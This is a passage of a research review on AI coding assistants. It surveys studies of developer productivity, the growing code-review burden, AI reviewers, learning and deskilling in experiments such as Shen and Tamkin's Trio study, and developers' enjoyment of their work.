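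Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment. For agents, they can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total staff, but their estimate for engineers is too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 13.8%. Who gets hired can also change while total staff stays stable. Raymond and Dillon, for example, found that junior hiring dropped after firms bought Copilot. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives, who on balance expected AI to reduce jobs only slightly in the near term. Larger companies leaned more towards cutting routine clerical jobs, and smaller companies towards adding technical jobs.

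### Microsoft's command-line agents

Merged pull requests are a step closer to finished software than lines of code. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that Microsoft engineers who took up Claude Code or GitHub's command-line agent in January 2026 merged 24% more pull requests over four months than predicted without the agents (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). They based the prediction on 15 months of the engineers' earlier output and the output of colleagues who never used the tools.

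The early users volunteered, so they may have diverged from other developers even without the agents. Murphy-Hill and colleagues tested this by pretending that the rollout had happened on 6 October 2025. They found a change of −1.1%, with an interval that includes zero, as expected if the method works. This makes a long-standing difference in trends unlikely, but the test can't detect one that began in January, for example if keen engineers started new projects then and adopted the agents for that reason.

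The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April. The intervals around these estimates overlap widely, so they don't clearly show the fading that other researchers saw in open-source projects after they adopted Cursor. However, four months is a short time. The study also did not measure whether the extra pull requests were good or whether they benefited customers, and Microsoft owns the maker of one of the two tools.

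### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company gave its engineers a year to double their merged pull requests per person by using AI. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers.

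Developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with the output of coworkers whose AI use didn't change that month. They estimate that AI made developers about 1.5 times as productive, measured by pull requests. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest came as they used it more.

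The remaining increase reached all developers at the same time. It could have come from better models, automated review or something unrelated to AI, so the total effect of AI is between 1.5 and 2.09 times if the main estimate is right. That estimate may be too high. Two stricter methods gave gains of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, although these methods tend to understate an effect that grows over time. Productive developers also accumulate more AI-written code, so their higher output may partly explain their higher AI use.

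When a count becomes a target, people have a reason to inflate it. These developers show little sign of having done so by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But He and colleagues had no data on what the additional code achieved for the company or its customers. The average developer's monthly Claude Code bill rose from $42 in July 2025 to $856, or roughly $19 per pull request, in April 2026.

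The gain was 44% in codebases started since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, where it could be due to chance. That fits METR's early finding that AI helped little with mature code.

### Who reads the extra code

The company's reviewers could not keep up with the authors.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
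| Share reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled, and the share that got no human review rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of unreviewed pull requests rose about ninefold. The number with a written comment still rose by about two-thirds, which shows that reviewers had not stopped working carefully, but the amount of code rose much faster.

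The share of pull requests that undid earlier work did not go up, and He and colleagues found no surge of bug fixes after AI-written changes. These findings are some reassurance about sudden failures, but they are weak evidence about technical debt, which takes longer to show.

Human review has held up better in some open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, about the same share as before agents. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap vanished when the analysis weighted contributors appropriately, so it depends on who submits the code. Among people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%.

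Review also takes more effort than it used to. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. They asked subsets of the developers how often certain problems came up compared with before AI-assisted coding.

| Problem | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
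| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The reviewer was less thorough than they wanted to be | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |

In interviews, reviewers said they could no longer read a reliable colleague's code quickly. One now gives every change the "exact same scrutiny as if an intern has written the code". Another recalled an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken the way nearly everyone views their mail, which the team noticed only after merging it.

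Reviewers also review AI-written changes differently. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, a 2026 survey, 239 respondents ranked eight review activities by time spent. For AI-written changes, running the code moved up the ranking and writing feedback moved down. This makes sense if the author can't explain why the code looks the way it does, since the reviewer then has to run it to find out.

### AI reviewers

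Teams increasingly have another AI review code first. According to GitHub figures cited in Osmani's *Agentic Code Review*, Copilot has done over 60 million reviews, and an agent takes part in more than one in five reviews on the site. A few companies go further. Newman and colleagues cite StrongDM, which tells its agents that people must not review the code. The Debian project, by contrast, requires human review of every change.

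In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 68% of developers who used AI for code review thought it had made their reviews faster, 11% thought it had made them slower, and 78% thought the reviews had become better. Yet these developers had slightly more trouble keeping up with the review volume than those who reviewed without AI, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are the ones who turn to it. We can't tell from the survey how they would have managed without AI, and the comparison group was small because 82% of respondents had used AI for reviewing.

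*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 open-source maintainers who began using GitHub's Copilot reviewer in 2025 or early 2026 with others who had not yet done so. With Copilot's help, pull requests by people were merged slightly faster. An open one was about 4% more likely to be merged at any given moment, and the advantage was smaller for larger changes. Pull requests by bots were about 21% less likely to be merged. Most of these bots were simple programs that do routine jobs such as updating libraries, so this result is not evidence about coding agents.

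The maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests than expected, and each one drew about 14% more comments. Xu and colleagues think that fast feedback encourages people to submit more. Human contributions jumped in the first month but later fell below those of the comparison group, while bot contributions kept growing. The comparison can't rule out that maintainers switched on the AI reviewer because they saw more work coming.

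Meta has used AI to take some changes away from human reviewers altogether. Over one year, the number of changes per developer there rose by 51%, mostly because of agents, and the share that got a review within 24 hours fell. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system that approves safe changes in several steps:

1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code that falls under financial reporting law, and any source of automated changes with a poor record.
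2. A model trained on past changes estimates the risk of an incident. By default, only the safest 5% of changes by people can go on. For batches of AI-written changes with a clean record, the safest half can.
3. A language model reads the change. It must find no sign of risk and be at least 8 out of 10 confident that the change is safe.
4. Automated checks run before the change goes in.

The system had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Developers later reverted these changes a third as often as others, and their rate of serious incidents was one-fiftieth that of others. Those comparisons make the system look better than it is, because it picks the changes least likely to cause trouble. The same applies to the median review time, which was 35% shorter than for changes that people reviewed. Adams and colleagues also report that the time to close a change fell by "over 330%",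 which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%.

Removing easy changes saves reviewers a smaller share of their time than of their reviews, because easy changes are quick to review. In an invented example, reviewers receive 60 simple changes that take five minutes each to review and 40 others that take half an hour each. Reviewing all 100 takes 25 hours. If AI handles the simple ones, reviewers have 60% fewer reviews to do but save only 5 hours, or 20% of their time.

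Bigger savings would require AI to shorten the difficult reviews. In Demirer and colleagues' model, an hour of human attention would then clear more AI-written code, raising the output of review and every later stage. They expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as tools take over later stages. Their data provide some support for this, since commits by early users of Claude Code rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, but they have no matching result for releases.

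The developers whom Newman and colleagues surveyed found it most helpful when their company gave them time and support for reviewing, and when the code's authors did more of the checking before asking anyone else to read it. An author who has an AI reviewer check a change and then fixes what it finds uses some of the time saved on coding, but spares a colleague from finding the same faults.

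## Learning and keeping skills: the Trio experiment and what followed

Programmers can check AI-written code properly only if they understand it, and until recently they gained most of that understanding by writing code and fixing their own mistakes. An assistant that takes over this work could hinder *skill formation* (learning to do something new) or *skill retention* (keeping an ability one already has). Researchers have tested skill formation in several experiments, most of them small, but they know much less about retention.

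### Learning a new library with and without AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the best-known experiment, which was done at Anthropic. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 developers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from another computer. The web shop might use Trio to ask three suppliers for their prices at once instead of one after another.

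Participants had at most 35 minutes to write two small programs, which came with instructions and a short explanation of the ideas they needed. One program had to print a message every second while other functions ran, and the other had to retrieve records and cope with missing ones. Everyone could search the web. Half the participants, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Participants knew a quiz would follow, but the researchers asked them to work as fast as they could. The quiz had 14 questions on concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and nobody could use AI for it.

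| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score | 50% | 67% |
| Average time on the tasks | about 23 minutes | about 25 minutes |
| Finished both tasks | 26 of 26 | 22 of 26 |
| Median number of errors while coding | 1 | 3 |

The scores come from Anthropic's own summary. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.01), but the difference in time could easily have done so. Even people with seven or more years of experience scored lower on average with AI.

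AI did save a significant amount of time in an earlier pilot with 20 people. Those without AI had got stuck on ordinary Python syntax, so the assistant had probably saved time largely on details unrelated to Trio. Shen and Tamkin therefore added syntax hints for the main experiment.

The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions and smallest on reading code. This line is meant to pause a program for a second:

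```python
trio.sleep(1)         # does not pause, only causes a warning
await trio.sleep(1)   # pauses for one second
```

A programmer who forgets `await`, sees that nothing pauses and works out why learns something about how Trio runs functions. Participants without AI ran into such errors much more often, which may be why they were better at spotting them later. This explanation is plausible, but Shen and Tamkin had not planned in advance to compare scores by type of question, so that comparison is weaker evidence than the overall score.

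### Six ways of using the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
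| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The table suggests that developers can use AI and still learn, provided they ask for explanations. It doesn't prove this, because developers were randomly assigned the assistant but chose how to use it. About 70% of the AI group had used asyncio, an older library for the same kind of programming. Someone who already knows the ideas can ask precise questions about them and will also do better in the quiz, while someone who is lost may keep pasting error messages into the chat and might have scored badly even without AI.

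The groups are also tiny. If one of the two people who averaged 86% had scored 40 points lower, their average would have been 66%, about the same as the next two groups. Anthropic acknowledges that the analysis does not establish a causal link. To establish one, researchers would have to randomly assign how participants use AI.

Nine participants retyped the assistant's code instead of pasting it. They took about as long as people without AI but scored no better than those who pasted, so typing alone seems to teach little. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, calculates that AI users were 25% faster, excluding the retypers. Excluding them after the fact undoes the random assignment. But few developers would retype code at work, so the experiment is a poor measure of how much time AI saves there.

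### Newer tools and later quizzes

Goedecke also objects that GPT-4o was already an old model. But GPT-4o could solve both tasks correctly, so it isn't clear that a better model would have taught people more. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because they require even less thought from the user.

An experiment in *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) partly supports them. Fifty-four computer science students built a web game similar to noughts and crosses. One group used an agent that edited their files. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt most of the code themselves. The students with the agent finished faster and more accurately, but did much worse on questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations.

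Everyone then had to add features to their game without the agent. The two groups did about equally well, apparently because the students who had used it started with better code but understood it less. The agent used GPT-4.1, which is now an older model, and the researchers tested whether students understood one program, not whether they had learned a lasting skill.

Newer tools probably do more to change the Trio result on time. In *From Assistants to Agents*, Appelt and Glauben (2026) gave 24 developers tasks in an unfamiliar codebase. Those using GitHub's Copilot agent took 61.7% less time than those using its chat assistant, and they moved from working with the tool to watching it.

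Another weakness of the Trio experiment is that the quiz came straight after the tasks. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested 55 students immediately after they wrote three short programs in C and again 48 hours later.

| | ChatGPT | Web search without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the code | 89% | 69% |
| Recall, immediately | 41% | 53% |
| Recall, after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |

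The gap was still there two days later. But some questions covered details of the students' submitted solutions, so part of the gap may reflect poor memory of code they had not written. Other experiments have found no gap. Bergh and Vassar cite an early one in which novices learning Python with AI remembered about as much as those learning without it, both immediately afterward and a week later. None of these experiments lasted the months or years developers usually take to build skill.

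### Whether developers still need to understand the code

Goedecke accepts that people who delegate a task learn less from it, but argues that companies pay engineers to deliver software, not to learn. Engineers who finish more tasks may also learn more in total. If they learn 75% as much from each task, they need to do a third more tasks to learn the same amount (1/0.75 = 1.33). This assumes the extra tasks teach something new, and Goedecke suspects that nothing replaces working through a codebase by hand.

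Much of today's knowledge might also become unnecessary. *What 40 Software Engineering Researchers Talk About When They Talk About AI* raises the possibility that generated code will become "the new bytecode". Bytecode is the low-level instructions that a program called a compiler produces from a programmer's code, and hardly anyone reads it. Programmers can usually trust a compiler's output without looking because it follows fixed rules, but an agent has to guess what an unclear request means, and somebody has to notice when it guesses wrong. Tests catch many such mistakes but not all, as the 19 regressions in Bun's port showed.

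In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) directly measured how much understanding code helps with checking it. Their 35 participants, who were students, academics and professional developers, each wrote one short Java program by hand and another with a chat assistant. The researchers then planted errors in both programs and in a third that the participant had never seen.

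| | Written by hand | Written with AI | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

AI cut the average time for writing a program from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds, but added half a minute of searching. The share of errors that participants missed also rose, from 11.5% to 20%. Those errors may not matter in a program that formats dates, but a single one could outweigh the time saved in a program that charges customers.

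Participants often recognised errors because they remembered the original code, which would help less a month later. Each program was only one function long, and the gap may be different in a large system. Several participants said they understood small pieces of generated code about as well as their own, but expected this to change as programs grew.

InfoQ (2026) also quotes the writer Tom Smykowski, who objects that the Trio experiment shows how AI affects learning new things, not how it affects programmers in general. He is right, and his objection matters most for claims that AI is making experienced programmers worse.

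### Do experienced programmers lose ability?

*AI as Teammate* (2026), an article on medical training, defines *deskilling* as the decline of a skill someone already had, because AI has taken over the practice that maintained it. The Trio experiment can't show deskilling, since none of the participants knew Trio beforehand. Yet *Vibe Coding* counts it as evidence of skill atrophy, and *Agents That Teach* (2026) cites it to support the same idea.

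A proper test would measure experienced programmers' skills without AI, randomly assign half of them to stop using it for several months, and then measure everyone without AI again. There appears to be no published experiment like this, or even a simpler one that tests programmers' unaided ability before and after long use of AI. METR had difficulty finding developers willing to work without AI, which suggests one reason.

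The available studies of programmers mostly ask them about their work. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed 95 professional engineers twice, six months apart, but measured their perceptions, not their ability. Programmers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported that they broke problems into parts, stepped through code with a debugger and read documentation less often when using AI. Less practice could weaken these skills, though programmers may be practising others instead, such as planning larger systems and directing agents.

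The most discussed evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of 19 experienced doctors who examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. When working without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. Critics point out that the patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas. The number of adenomas found per examination also did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of skill.

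Experienced programmers may be losing ability, and the lack of practice gives some reason to expect it, but nobody has shown it. A lost skill may also return faster than a new one forms, in which case a short decline would matter less.

### Giving up sooner when AI is gone

Skill also depends on how long people keep trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, April 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. Participants solved fraction problems or answered questions about short texts, and none of the experiments involved programming. One group had a GPT-5 assistant that gave the answer on request, until the researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems.

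| Last three problems | Solved, after losing AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after losing AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second experiment is more reliable than the first. In the first, the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants could pass this check with the assistant's help. In the second, everyone took a short test before using AI, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipped problems was no longer statistically significant.

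People who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the last problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group that never had AI. The two AI groups had similar scores before using it. This pattern resembles the one in the Trio experiment and has the same limitation, which is that participants chose how to use the assistant.

The results are weak evidence about programmers' persistence. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and payment did not depend on correct answers, so participants lost no money by skipping a problem, whereas a developer can't skip fixing a broken payment page. The group without AI had also practised on every earlier problem, so some of the difference probably comes from the AI group's missed practice rather than damage to an ability they already had.

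### The habits of 669 developers

If agents made programmers less persistent, programmers might do less of the work themselves. Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 codebases before and after they began working with agents, and compared them with 228 developers in codebases where no agents were active. The agent users' coding effort stayed stable. They did somewhat more testing, and their pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer.

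Their code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But reviews changed in the same way in the codebases without agents, so Awan attributes this to a wider trend. (The wider trend might itself involve AI, because developers in the comparison group may have used autocomplete or chatbots.)

These results count against the idea that agents quickly make developers stop trying. They don't show whether developers kept their ability, because someone can work as hard as before while forgetting how to do a job unaided. The longer descriptions also may not reflect developers' effort, since agents can write them.

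### Making people explain the code first

One way to preserve learning is to make developers explain AI-written code before they can use it. Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, tested this with 78 novices and randomly assigned how they used AI, which Shen and Tamkin had not done. Participants had 90 minutes to build a website for choosing university courses. A third worked without AI, and a third used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely. The rest used the same model but had to explain in writing why each block of its code worked before they could add it. A second model graded each explanation. If the grade was too low, it gave the participant guiding questions, and they had to try again.

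Sankaranarayanan then took AI away from everyone and planted a bug in their programs by removing the word `await` from some lines and deleting code that handled failed requests. Participants had 30 minutes to fix it.

| | Without AI | Free use of AI | AI with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average building time | 88 minutes | 48 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Average score for the website | 65% | 92% | 89% |
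| Repaired the bug without AI | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

Explaining the code took about 16 of the 40 minutes that AI had saved, and raised the share who could repair the bug from 23% to 62%. Because the groups were small, the 95% interval for that increase runs from roughly 14 to 63 percentage points. The benefit is very likely real in this setting, but its size is uncertain.

This result may not carry over to other bugs. The prompt asked how the code handled "state updates", and the planted bug was in that part of the program, so participants who had to explain it had in effect revised for the test. Initially, 72% of participants described the interruptions as annoying or an obstacle. A professional who had to explain every routine endpoint would probably switch the feature off, so it may work better if it applies only to code the developer needs to learn.

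Hints are a milder version of the same idea. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which school pupils who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it, though a version designed as a tutor reduced some of the harm. Anthropic and OpenAI offer learning modes, but the Trio experiment did not test them. *Agents That Teach* proposes agents that point out small things worth learning during ordinary work, but the design has no results yet.

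Developers can also read agents' changes more carefully, but the evidence suggests this may not be enough. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time answered 78% of the questions about their code correctly, while those who let edits through automatically answered 62% correctly. The students who reviewed each file had known more to begin with, and even they scored below the average for students who had mostly written their own code.

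*AI as Teammate* calls practising without AI the simplest remedy, in principle, for a loss of skill. Goedecke suggests that engineers may one day spend 20% of their time studying their codebases by hand. No experiment seems to have tested whether practising regularly without AI preserves professional programmers' skills, or how much practice they would need.

### How juniors become seniors

Junior developers have the most to learn, and in several trials they also seemed to gain the most speed from AI. A commenter quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) calls this a "Catch-22", because using AI well takes experience that people used to get by doing the work AI now does. *Coding With AI* (2025), which analyses practitioners' accounts, describes a similar "paradox of skill development", in which AI takes over the small tasks that beginners learned from.

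The Trio experiment is some support for this worry, but it does not follow that juniors should avoid AI. A team can decide task by task. Suppose the web shop's junior developer has to repair the code that asks suppliers for prices. Doing it by hand takes 60 minutes and using an agent takes 15, so learning costs 45 minutes. If understanding the code then saves five minutes each time the developer reviews or repairs something similar, the time pays off after nine such jobs. Someone who works on that code every week gets there in about two months. Someone who will never see it again should let the agent do it. (These numbers are invented, and a single serious error caught in review could repay the time at once.)

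Raymond and Dillon found that junior hiring fell after firms bought Copilot. That fall may damage training more than the tools themselves do, because people who don't get a first job miss both the practice and the help of senior colleagues. *Vibe Coding* reports that coding bootcamps, another route into the profession, have also shrunk sharply. The co-founder of one that closed blamed AI's effect on entry-level jobs.

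It is also unclear how AI compares with the help junior developers traditionally got. Shen and Tamkin had no group that could ask an experienced colleague. A colleague might have given away the answer, as AI can, or might have asked what the developer had tried so far.

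## What developers enjoy, and the dispute over craftsmanship

Coding assistants also affect how much developers enjoy their work, depending partly on which tasks they hand over. Developers who dislike writing tests may be glad to stop, but those who became programmers to build features may not want an agent to build them.

### Which work developers hand over

Before agents became common, developers mostly wanted to hand over the work they enjoyed least. Sergeyuk and colleagues surveyed 481 experienced developers in 71 countries about five activities: implementing new features, writing tests, sorting bug reports, refactoring, and writing text such as documentation (JetBrains Research, 2025). According to *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, respondents enjoyed implementing features most and were least willing to delegate it. They enjoyed writing tests and text least and most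 wanted to delegate them. For all five activities, developers who enjoyed the work more tended to be less willing to delegate it, though the link was not statistically significant for one.

An earlier JetBrains survey had a similar result. Developers spent much of their time writing and understanding code, but they wanted to keep that work and hand over the unpleasant tasks around it. Many were therefore least willing to give up the work where a tool could save them the most time.

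By 2026, agent users were handing over much of that part too. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) surveyed 171 developers who used agents at least monthly and 69 who did not, asking who should do each of 19 tasks. The table shows the share who said a person should do all or most of the task, and the share who said the agent should. The rest said the work should be split about equally.

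| Task | Users: person | Users: agent | Non-users: person | Non-users: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a change is ready to ship | 86% | 6% | 96% | 3% |
| Decide when and why to refactor | 74% | 9% | 89% | 1% |
| Develop and criticise ideas for a plan | 54% | 15% | 72% | 6% |
| Review a change for problems | 36% | 36% | 51% | 18% |
| Write the code and check it with tests | 15% | 66% | 59% | 21% |
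| Carry out routine refactoring and clean-up | 8% | 78% | 46% | 40% |
| Build throwaway prototypes | 4% | 84% | 41% | 38% |

Two-thirds of the users said the agent should write code, which is a large part of implementing a feature. This doesn't prove that developers changed their minds, because the two surveys questioned different people, and Ververs and colleagues asked who should do a task, not who would enjoy it. They recruited respondents through their own networks and LinkedIn groups, and 63% of those who named a country worked in Germany. Implementing a feature also includes deciding what it must do, and 83% of users said people should make that decision.

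The survey also asked developers to describe how they would like to work with an agent, and 154 did. Most gave practical reasons, such as speed or the risk of errors, but 14 answers included a personal preference. One respondent sees software as a craft and finds judging an agent's code "quickly gets boring, repetitive". Another, who has coded for almost 30 years, wrote "I never want to write a single line again." The question did not ask about enjoyment, so 14 out of 154 probably understates the share of developers who have such preferences.

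### Enjoyment, focus and control

Experienced developers who are interested in agents mostly enjoy using them. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, surveyed 99 developers with an average of almost 13 years in the profession. On average, they rated their enjoyment of working with agents, compared with working without them, at 5.11 out of 6. One wrote that it felt "like rediscovering computers again for the first time". Another, who is on disability, said agents had made it possible to code again. The respondents still had to change the agent's code about half the time on average, and none thought an agent could replace human decisions.

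Huang and colleagues found these people through AI-related projects on GitHub, and only 6% of those they e-mailed responded. They acknowledge that this favoured people who already liked AI. They also watched 13 developers who had adopted AI because their workplaces required it, and all of them were positive too. This is some evidence that positive views extend beyond enthusiasts, but the researchers recruited nearly all 13 through their own networks, and someone who hated the tools would be unlikely to volunteer to demonstrate them for an hour.

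*Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at a large software company, run when Copilot was mainly for autocomplete and chat. Of the 106 engineers in the final analysis, 42 already used Copilot. The researchers had randomly assigned the others either to start using it for three weeks or to keep working without AI. Among the 35 who started, average agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61 on a five-point scale.

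The developers' ratings of how they felt at work did not change significantly. But when the researchers asked whether the tool had affected how they felt about their work, 66% said it had. Engineering Enablement's *Findings from Microsoft’s 3-week study on Copilot use* reports that some became excited, while others felt they urgently had to learn more or be left behind. Opposite reactions can cancel out in an average, so both results may be right.

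The rise in liking is fairly convincing, but three weeks is short enough that novelty could explain part of it. About a quarter of each group did not follow their instructions. The researchers also compared the new users' ratings before and after the trial, rather than comparing the change in those ratings with the change in the group without AI, so they made less use of the random assignment.

Developers can value an AI tool while parts of their job get worse. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe questioned the same 95 engineers in October 2024 and April 2025. Perceived productivity hardly changed, and 84% of the wider sample at each date reported an improvement. But the share of the 95 who said AI had worsened at least one of three aspects of their experience rose from 14% to 27%. These aspects were how quickly they got useful feedback, how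 much mental effort the work took, and how well they could concentrate without interruption.

Loss of concentration was the most common complaint, affecting 76% of the dissatisfied group by April. One engineer reported less time "in the zone" because of switching between tasks while the AI produced code. But the average rating for concentration fell only slightly, from 3.54 to 3.36, where 3 means that AI makes no difference. The typical respondent still thought AI helped slightly, and the fall could be due to chance. Ratings for feedback improved significantly. The unhappy minority therefore grew without a general decline. Changes in engineers' experience had no clear link to changes in their perceived productivity, so a company that asks only about productivity could miss the problem.

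*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards) found larger losses. Between June and September 2026, 48 people who had programmed with AI, most of them software engineers, rated each of 26 statements twice on a five-point scale, once for programming with AI and once for programming without it.

| Statement, in short | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| I become so focused that I don't notice time passing | 3.02 | 4.25 |
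| I have control over the design of the code | 3.38 | 4.54 |
| I talk through technical problems with colleagues | 3.06 | 4.00 |
| I lose track of what a piece of code should do | 3.73 | 2.85 |
| I switch between tasks in one session | 3.96 | 3.40 |
| I solve problems that matter to users or a project | 4.00 | 4.31 |
| I write large blocks of original code | 3.52 | 3.44 |

The differences are statistically significant except in the last two rows, where they could easily be due to chance. Psychologists call the absorption described in the first row *flow*, and Mali and colleagues suggest that waiting for an agent breaks it.

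Mali and colleagues found that the 34 programmers with at least five years of experience rated programming with AI 0.64 points lower on average than programming without it, after reversing the scores for negative statements. The gap was only 0.10 points for the 14 newer programmers. Most of them had programmed without AI for two years or less, so they had less to compare it with. The researchers also suggest that the experienced programmers may remember programming without AI too fondly.

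The survey did not define "programming with AI", which further weakens the ratings. One respondent may have been thinking of autocomplete and another of an agent working alone. Oddly, respondents reported writing as much original code with AI as without it. Some may have counted code that the AI produced for them.

A field study at the software company SAP suggests that developers can be satisfied with AI tools without feeling more fulfilled at work. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026) followed 22 developers there for four days. Sixteen were satisfied with their AI tools and none were dissatisfied. The developers found AI most helpful for monotonous tasks (4.50 out of 5), and less so for enjoyable ones (3.64) and creative ones (3.29). But their agreement with the statement that AI made them feel more fulfilled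 at work averaged only 2.91, and ten disagreed with it. Those ten didn't necessarily feel less fulfilled, since AI may have made no difference to them.

The same developers recorded 445 tasks during their normal work. They needed more mental effort for development tasks when they used AI, and they did not feel significantly more productive. This could be because they used AI for harder tasks. In set exercises, using autocomplete or chat alone made the work feel easier than using no AI, but using both for the same task did not.

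### Why the surveys disagree

Some of the disagreement may come from who answers. Suppose half of all developers rate their enjoyment of AI at 5 out of 6 and the other half at 3, so the true average is 4. A survey of people who follow AI projects might consist of 90% enthusiasts, which gives an average of 4.8. A survey that appeals to people worried about their profession might have only 30% enthusiasts, and its average would be 3.6. Both would report their respondents' views correctly. (The numbers are invented.)

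A survey of a tool's users may miss people who disliked it and stopped using it. In the first survey for the Copilot trial, 72% of engineers who had used the tool regularly liked AI coding tools, compared with 43% of the others. Perhaps only people who expected to like Copilot had kept using it, or perhaps they came to like it by using it. The experiment supports the second explanation to some extent, because engineers who started using Copilot through random assignment came to like it more.

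Some of the pessimism also comes from people who have not tried the tools. Mali and colleagues questioned nine programmers who had never programmed with AI. They expected to write much less original code and fix fewer bugs with it, but AI users reported almost no difference in either. With only nine people, this is at most a hint. These nine may also have avoided AI because they knew what they enjoy.

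Self-selection can't easily explain the change that Vella and Blincoe found, because the same 95 people answered both times. The surveys don't necessarily contradict each other, since they asked about different things. A developer may lose long stretches of concentration and still enjoy the day more because they get more done.

Together, these studies suggest that most users like having the tools, and that a loss of focus and control is a common complaint, particularly among experienced programmers. None of the studies reliably estimates the share of all developers who now enjoy their work less.

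### The argument that craft is lost

Craftsmanship is skill in making code well, and the value people place on doing so for its own sake. Those who fear that AI is destroying it rely on an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Writing code by hand gives programmers pleasure, builds their understanding of the program and sustains their standards.
2. When they delegate the writing, they lose these benefits.
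3. The hours they save do not make up for the loss.

A programmer can accept that writing code by hand has all these benefits and still reject the conclusion, for instance because other parts of the job provide them too.

### Pleasure in writing code

Many programmers enjoyed the work before AI. Mali and colleagues cite a survey of 684 open-source developers, about 73% of whom always or frequently lost track of time while programming. In the essay *The Software Engineering Identity Crisis* (2025), Vella argues that many engineers built their identity on making things themselves, and that supervising an AI is a different job. Nolan Lawson, a web developer, accepts in *We Mourn Our Craft* (2026), an elegy for coding by hand, that the tools work, but he expects programmers to miss shaping code themselves.

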